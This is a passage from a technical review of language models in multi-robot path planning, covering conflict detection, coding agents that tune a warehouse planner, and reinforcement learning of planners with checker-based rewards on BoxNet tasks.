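Rastogi's *Tensor-Coord* uses a loop similar to that of conflict-based search, but GPT-5 writes the separate routes and revises them when a program finds a conflict, for up to five rounds.

The unusual part is how the program looks for conflicts. It puts the plans into a tensor, a three-dimensional table of robots, time steps and actions. A chosen action gets the value 0.8, and the other six share the remaining 0.2. The program then approximates the table as a sum of simple patterns and measures what they leave unexplained. If ρ(*i*, *t*) is the unexplained part for robot *i* at time *t*, the conflict score for two robots is

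CS(*i*, *j*, *t*) = ρ(*i*, *t*) × ρ(*j*, *t*),

and a score above 0.15 counts as a conflict.

The table contains actions but not positions, which is a serious flaw. Suppose A moves right from (0,0) and B moves left from (2,0), so they collide at (1,0). If B starts at (2,2) instead, the same moves are safe. Both cases produce the same table, so any score based on the table alone is the same for both, although Rastogi argues that a collision always raises the score under mild conditions. The method must therefore either miss the collision or report one that doesn't exist.

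The messages to the model include the cell to avoid, so the program must calculate the robots' positions at some point and can then compare them directly. For three robots over 20 steps, this takes 60 comparisons and finds every same-cell conflict.

The experiments don't show that the tensor helps. Rastogi compared the full loop with methods that lacked its feedback rounds, including a central planner that wrote all the plans in one answer. A fair test would give that planner the same number of rounds with an ordinary collision checker. Each setting had only five runs. With five robots on a six-by-six grid, only one run ended without conflicts, and the average was still 10.4 conflicts per run. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which settings did better.

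Even a run without conflicts may not have completed the task. When the model received too many constraints, it sometimes returned an empty answer for a robot, and the program then had that robot wait throughout, which avoided many conflicts but meant that it delivered nothing.

### Improving a warehouse planner in advance

Language models can also help before the robots start moving. Tang and colleagues had coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software on their own, adapt a general planner to one simulated warehouse. The warehouse is modeled on an existing one and has 691 free cells, most of them in corridors one cell wide, and 100 robots that can each carry two items. The original planner, based on LaCAM, took 4.8 milliseconds per call and completed 1.23 tasks per time step.

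The agents could change any part of the planning algorithm but not the map, the stream of tasks or the test program. Each of the six campaigns had 100 official tests, on task sequences that the agents couldn't see. The researchers then ran each campaign's best planner on 20 new sequences. In the table, "papers" means that every idea had to cite one of 137 research summaries.

| Model | Source of ideas | Gain in official tests | Gain on new sequences | Planner time per run |
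|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | – | – | 2–4 s |
| Opus 5.5 | Papers | 60% | 63% | 21 s |
| Opus 5.5 | Any | 52% | 55% | 190 s |
| Fable 5.1 | Papers | 53% | 54% | 11 s |
| Fable 5.1 | Any | 43% | 44% | 94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | Papers | 22% | 22% | 3 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Papers | 22% | 24% | 342 s |

The gains on new sequences show that the agents hadn't just exploited the test cases. Some of the gain came from extra computing time, because a faulty stopping rule had left more than 99% of the original planner's time limit unused. The extra time can't explain all of the gain, since the planner that used the most time was among the least improved. Each combination of model and setting had only one campaign, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

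Three of the four Claude campaigns found the same bottleneck. A robot loading an item in a narrow aisle blocks everyone behind it, and robots entering the aisle push exiting robots deeper into it. The agents gave priority to exiting robots and penalized jobs behind occupied cells. One such change added 45 lines of code and raised throughput from 1.24 to 1.38.

The improved planners also did better than the original in 40 of 42 tests under other conditions, such as a different layout or fleet size. They did worst when 80% of the tasks were outbound deliveries. In that case, the Claude planners beat the original by only 3% to 10%, and the two GPT planners did 6% worse. A site whose orders change with the season might need a new campaign.

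With help from a language model, the researchers reviewed all 102 changes that had raised a campaign's best score. The median change was 27 lines long. In the most successful campaign, 7 of the 24 changes only adjusted a constant, 10 were simple rules that an expert could verify, and 7 needed careful review. The review found problems that did not show up in the scores. For example, one planner spent up to 880 milliseconds on simulations and then gave its main search a new one-second limit, so a call could exceed the permitted time.

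A validator that the agents left unchanged checked every joint move for same-cell and swap conflicts, so a bad change could slow deliveries but not cause a collision in the simulation. On a real floor, avoiding collisions also depends on robots being where the planner expects them, and the researchers have not yet tested the new planners on physical robots.

Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, obtained similar gains with more human direction. On the most crowded map from a 2024 planning competition, with 800 robots on 819 free cells, their agent's planner completed 35% more tasks than the better of the two leading entries. The agent worked for 42 hours and cost about $700. In a simulated warehouse with 65 robots, another planner completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for the operator's tuned system. That search took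 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

The warehouse planner has a stronger guarantee than a validator alone can provide. It starts a movement only if the robot's path is clear of all other robots and the whole team could still return afterwards to a set of safe positions, from which the robots can rearrange themselves like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. Eder and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and eventually finish every job that stays assigned. But they describe the resulting code as monolithic and hard to audit, whereas Tang and colleagues could review theirs one small change at a time.

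### What a solver leaves for the model to do

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina objected to combining language models with path-finding tools. If the tool resolves conflicts between robots, they argued, it has already solved the problem and the model has contributed nothing. If the tool plans for one robot at a time, something else still has to do the hard part, which is working out which conflicts to avoid.

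For pure path finding, when a program already has the map, the starting cells and the goals, a conventional planner is faster and more reliable than a language model. There is no useful role for the language model in choosing the moves.

The objection is weaker when the goals are written as ordinary sentences. No path planner can determine from "shelf 4 stores a dozen product 3" what has to move where. In PIP-LLM, the model turned such sentences into goals, and its mistakes caused failures that no solver could have prevented.

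A model can also help when a task has no formal description yet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote working BoxLift programs from a plain-language description, though it rarely solved the tasks directly. In that test it wrote a new program for every case. A company that faces the same kind of task every day could keep one good program, have an engineer test it, and call the model again only when the rules change.

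The experiments by Tang and colleagues are the most direct evidence against the objection. Their coding agents started with a planner that could already resolve conflicts and still raised its throughput by 22% to 60%.

Some tasks don't fit any of these divisions. PIP-LLM assumes that the set of objects is fixed and that actions always succeed, so it would need a way to replan if a box slipped or a new one appeared. A solver also needs exact statements of the goal and of what each action does. Where nobody can provide these, a language model may have to choose the actions itself.

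## Training a model on checked plans

The remedies so far add something to an unchanged language model, such as a checker, reviewers or a solver. A developer can also train the model itself, and the checker that rejects bad plans can provide the training signal. In *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models this way to be central planners for teams of robot arms.

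### How a checker can train a planner

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The score is called a verifiable reward if a program can work it out by testing the output. One update has four stages:

1. The model writes several different plans for the same task. Ji and colleagues used eight.
2. A simulator carries out each plan and records any broken rules and whether the team reaches its goal.
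3. A formula turns each result into a reward.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that plans with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The reward has three terms:

reward = format + execution − efficiency penalty

The format term is 0.1 if the answer has the required layout of written reasoning followed by a plan. The execution term is 1 if the plan completes the task without breaking a rule, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency penalty is 0.1 for each step beyond the length of a reference plan produced by an A* search program. A successful plan never scores below 0.2, however long it is.

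The table gives the rewards for a task with an eight-step reference plan.

| Answer | Format | Execution | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 8 steps | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Succeeds in 11 steps | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds in 20 steps | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2, the minimum for a success |
| Has a collision, 8 steps | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Can't be parsed | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four plans receive rewards of 1.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.46, so the adjusted rewards are about 1.3, 0.6, −0.9 and −1.1. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the first two plans and less likely to produce the others.

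If every plan in the group has a collision and none is too long, they all score 0.1, so every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula also applies the length penalty to failed plans, so a group of long failed plans would only teach the model to produce shorter failed plans.

### BoxNet2D and BoxNet3D

In the original BoxNet, the planner picks each arm's action from a menu. In BoxNet2D, it writes coordinates instead. The arms stand at corners where cells meet, and an order such as "[0.75, 0.75] -> [1.25, 0.25], True" tells an arm to move between two points while carrying a box. The simulator makes three checks:

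- Reach: the destination must be less than one unit from the arm's base along each axis. An arm based at (1, 1) can reach (1.25, 1.75) but not (2.25, 1.75).
- Arm collisions: an arm's path can't cross another arm or its path.
- Object collisions: two boxes can't have the same coordinates.

The check for arm collisions has to cover the whole movement. If one arm moves from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75) while another moves from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.75, 0.25), their paths cross at (0.5, 0.5), even though the arms start and finish at four different points. A program that checked only for shared or swapped positions would accept this step.

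BoxNet3D simulates industrial robot arms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each arm can reach only a ring-shaped area around its base, and a conventional motion planner turns the language model's coordinates into joint movements. BoxNet2D has 55,000 training tasks and 250 test tasks, compared with 1,800 and 160 for BoxNet3D.

### Results of the training

The models first learned to imitate worked examples in a supervised warm-up. For each example, the A* program found a plan for the task, and GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning that led to it, including checks of reach and collisions. Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 updates.

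| Model | BoxNet2D, whole plan | BoxNet2D, stepwise | BoxNet3D, whole plan | BoxNet3D, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 14% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, warm-up only | 45% | 31% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, fully trained | 87% | 75% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fully trained | 58% | 68% | 42% | 48% |

A trained model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 87% of 250 BoxNet2D tasks (95% interval about 82% to 91%), more than twice the rate of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The gap is too large to be chance. But the small model had been trained on thousands of similar tasks and o4-mini had not, so the result doesn't show that the small model is better at planning in general.

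Reinforcement learning helped most on crowded tasks. It raised Qwen3-4B's success rate over the warm-up alone by 13 percentage points with one box and by 53 points with five boxes.

Stepwise planning had no consistent advantage over whole-plan generation. For the trained Qwen3-4B, it did better on BoxNet3D but worse on BoxNet2D. In the stepwise tests, the model received new object positions after each step, but the researchers don't describe any chance to correct a rejected step. The mixed results fit the earlier evidence that much of the benefit of stepwise planning on grids came from the checker's corrections.

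The researchers attribute the lower scores on BoxNet3D to physical limits that the simpler simulator leaves out. BoxNet3D also had far fewer training tasks, which may have contributed. Either way, a model can learn only the rules its simulator enforces. For example, a planner trained with a checker that doesn't test for swap conflicts would not learn to avoid them.

### Learning the format without learning to plan

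When Ji and colleagues skipped the warm-up, both models' average reward rose by about 0.1 within ten updates and then levelled off. Since 0.1 is the reward for a correct format, the models had apparently learned to format an answer but not to plan. The published curves cover only the first 40 updates, so they don't rule out later progress.

A lack of successful plans to learn from explains this well for Qwen2.5-3B, which solved no BoxNet2D test tasks before training. It explains the result less fully for Qwen3-4B, which solved 14%. If every task were equally hard for that model, 70% of groups of eight plans would contain at least one success. But its successes were probably concentrated on easy tasks, leaving little to learn from on the others.

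Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI-R*, found a similar contrast with a model that uses pictures to plan for mixed teams of robots. Without a warm-up, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy at choosing suitable robots for a job from 4% to 94%, but its planning accuracy stayed below 1%. With a warm-up, planning accuracy reached 95%. The untrained model occasionally chose the right robots but almost never wrote a successful plan, so only choosing robots gave it enough successes to learn from.

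Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *SLoSa*. They trained small models to write plans as a single sequence of actions under added safety rules. The table shows how Qwen3-4B's answers changed.

| Outcome | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | 98.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Impossible action | 0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
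| Broken safety rule | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Goal missed | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Success | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% |

Supervised training removed nearly all the format errors, and reinforcement learning then reduced the number of impossible actions. The untrained model's 0% for impossible actions is misleading because the checker stopped at the first fault and nearly every answer failed the format check.

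Xu and colleagues also gave failed plans different rewards. A plan with a format error scored −1, while one that obeyed every rule but missed the goal scored between −0.3 and −0.1, depending on how close it came. The model can therefore learn which plans are better even from a group in which every plan failed. They didn't compare this method with an all-or-nothing reward, so the benefit of grading failures is unknown.

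The order of the penalties matters too. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) gave an unreadable plan a score of 0 and a readable plan with an impossible action a score of −0.1. Under this scheme, a model that rarely succeeded could raise its reward by writing unreadable plans.

### What written reasoning adds

Ji and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write plans without reasoning first. Its success rate on BoxNet2D was 26% after the warm-up, compared with 34% when trained to reason first, and 39% after reinforcement learning, compared with 58%.

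GPT-4o counted the checks in the models' reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 10.1 checks of reach per answer, up from 9.1, and 8.2 collision checks, up from 7.4. Its success rate nearly doubled, and more accurate checks are a likelier cause than an increase of about a tenth in their number. In one example, the researchers inserted a colliding move into the reasoning and prompted the models to check it. The fully trained model found the collision, but the model with only the warm-up missed it.

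Some comparisons with large models are also unfair because the models are tested without written reasoning. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, no model wrote out its reasoning before its plan. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 26.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 31%, while the small trained models reached 70.5% to 76%. In Fan, Xu and colleagues' *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), the older GPT-5.2 solved all 96 large problems from two of the same four planning domains, taking about 100 seconds per problem, though those problems may not have included the same safety rules.

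Training can also improve a model's results when it gets feedback on its errors. Fan and colleagues had a checker send errors back to Qwen3-14B. Before training, the model solved 25% of problems and needed an average of 4.1 attempts. After training, it solved 97.5% and needed an average of 1.2. The trained model solved 95.5% without the feedback loop, so nearly all the improvement came from training.

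### Plans shorter than the reference

On BoxNet2D, the trained Qwen3-4B's successful whole plans were on average 0.84 steps shorter than the A* reference plans. No plan can be shorter than an optimal one, so at least some of the reference plans must be longer than necessary. Even the untrained o4-mini's successful plans were 0.31 steps shorter than the reference when it planned step by step. Ji and colleagues nevertheless present the trained model's shorter plans as evidence that their planner is more efficient than A*.

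A* guarantees a shortest plan only if it considers every useful move and never overestimates the remaining plan length. The published program leaves moves out. From each state, it keeps only the first 20 legal joint actions it finds, and it finds those with one moving robot before those with several. On a large map, this limit can exclude every action in which robots move together. The program also moves a box only to places closer to its target, so it can't push a box aside to clear the way.

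The planner is therefore more efficient than this program, but how close its plans come to the shortest possible is unknown. The reference plans also served as examples in the warm-up, so the model may have learned some of their inefficiencies. Success rates are unaffected, because the simulator tests whether a plan works without comparing it to the reference.

One possible reason the plans became shorter than the reference is that shorter plans contain fewer actions that could break a rule, so training for success also favours them. The efficiency penalty doesn't directly explain the change, because a plan one step shorter than the reference gets the same reward of 1.1 as one of equal length.

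There is better evidence that the penalty reduces waste. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with and without it. Successful plans averaged 0.65 steps shorter than the reference with the penalty and 1.44 steps longer without it. Both versions used the same reference, so its flaws largely cancel out in the comparison. The success rate was 58% with the penalty and 52% without it.

Kang and colleagues report a much larger effect. When they added a length penalty, accuracy on difficult tasks rose from 8% to 96%. However, they count a plan as correct only if it is no longer than the reference plan, and without the penalty, plans averaged about two steps too long. Much of the gain may therefore come from shorter plans rather than more plans that work.

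### Training task and motion planning together

A plan can send every arm to a reachable place and still fail because the motion planner finds no clear path. In *Navigating the Clutter*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to work together in a version of BoxNet3D with up to nine robots and eight obstacles. One copy, the task planner, decides where each arm should go. The other, the motion planner, gives each arm a few intermediate points (waypoints) around obstacles, and a conventional algorithm connects them with joint movements.

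Training has three stages:

1. Both planners learn from worked examples.
2. Each planner goes through reinforcement learning separately.
3. Both continue with reinforcement learning together, and the motion planner practises on movements that the task planner requests.

In the third stage, the researchers use a search program to find which planner caused each failure. The program tests whether the failed movement was possible. If it was impossible, the task planner receives a penalty for requesting it. Otherwise, the movement becomes a training problem for the motion planner.

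The published penalty for impossible movements seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts max(0.2, 0.05*N), where *N* is the number of impossible steps, so a plan with none loses as much as a plan with four. Replacing "max" with "min" would make the penalty rise with each impossible step up to a limit of 0.2, which is probably what the researchers intended.

The next table shows the share of tasks completed with waypoints.

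| Training completed | One whole plan | New plan after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 29% | 35% |
| Separate reinforcement learning | 47% | 53% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 53% | 62% |

With the waypoint motion planner, GPT-5 completed 14% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro completed 19%. Each model wrote one complete plan per task and could not replan, so the fair comparison is with the trained planner's 53% rather than its 62%. The researchers also set Gemini 3 Pro to a low level of reasoning.

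The gain from joint training is less certain than the table suggests. The first two rows use the motion planner from the first stage, while the last row uses the jointly trained one, so a better motion planner could account for much of the improvement. When the researchers instead used one other motion planner with all of these task planners, joint training added only two points for whole plans and four for replanning.

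Motion planning still matters. With a fixed conventional motion planner and no waypoints, the best task planner's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. With waypoints, the most common remaining failure was a request for an impossible movement, which occurred in 17% of trials.

With GRPO, the task planner's accuracy collapsed after about 110 updates, so the researchers switched to a related method, GSPO, which stayed stable for all 160 updates. Training the best pair of planners took about 610 hours of computing on H100 chips. In a separate speed test, this pair took 49 seconds per task, including the simulation, while the researchers' own A* search took 580 seconds. But that search ran the physics simulator repeatedly and was not a specialised multi-robot solver, so the result is weak evidence of how the planners compare with the best conventional methods. All the tests took place in simulation.

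### Whether training carries over to other rules

A trained planner can still succeed on new arrangements of a familiar task. When Ji and colleagues shifted the positions of boxes and targets in BoxNet2D by up to 0.2 units, Qwen3-4B succeeded 87% of the time with whole plans. With robots at random corners, its success rate was 79%, although those tasks were slightly shorter on average. In the 2026 tests with obstacles, the best planner's success rate fell from 62% to 55% on new map sizes and to 49% on new robot layouts.

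Planning under new rules is a harder test for a trained model. Belcamino and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains, each with its own actions and rules. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were legal and reached the goal. On 500 problems from two other domains, none of its plans did, and reinforcement learning with a checker didn't help. The model mostly used the right syntax and obeyed the new domains' rules, but it went in circles without reaching the goal. A larger model, or one trained on many more domains, might do better.

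*SafeGen-LLM* does not contradict this result. Fan and colleagues describe their planner as generalising across domains, but all four test domains were also in its training data. The experiment therefore shows that one model can learn several sets of rules, but it does not test whether the model can apply its training to a new set. When Kang and colleagues tested their planner on tasks outside its training domain, accuracy fell from about 95% to 33%.

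Changing the format of plans or problems can lower a model's success rate. When Belcamino and colleagues trained the model to leave timestamps and brackets out of its plans, which did not change their meaning, its success rate on block-stacking problems fell from 90% to 4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 92%. Fan and colleagues found a smaller drop when they changed the input format. Their larger model, trained on formal problem descriptions, solved 95.5% of problems in that format, 92.5% in JSON and 84% in ordinary language.

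None of these experiments tested whether practice at avoiding collisions makes a planner better at combining the strengths of several robots. If a warehouse adds a new kind of rule, its engineers should therefore expect to retrain the planner. They would have to add the rule to the checker anyway, and the updated checker could then provide the rewards for retraining.
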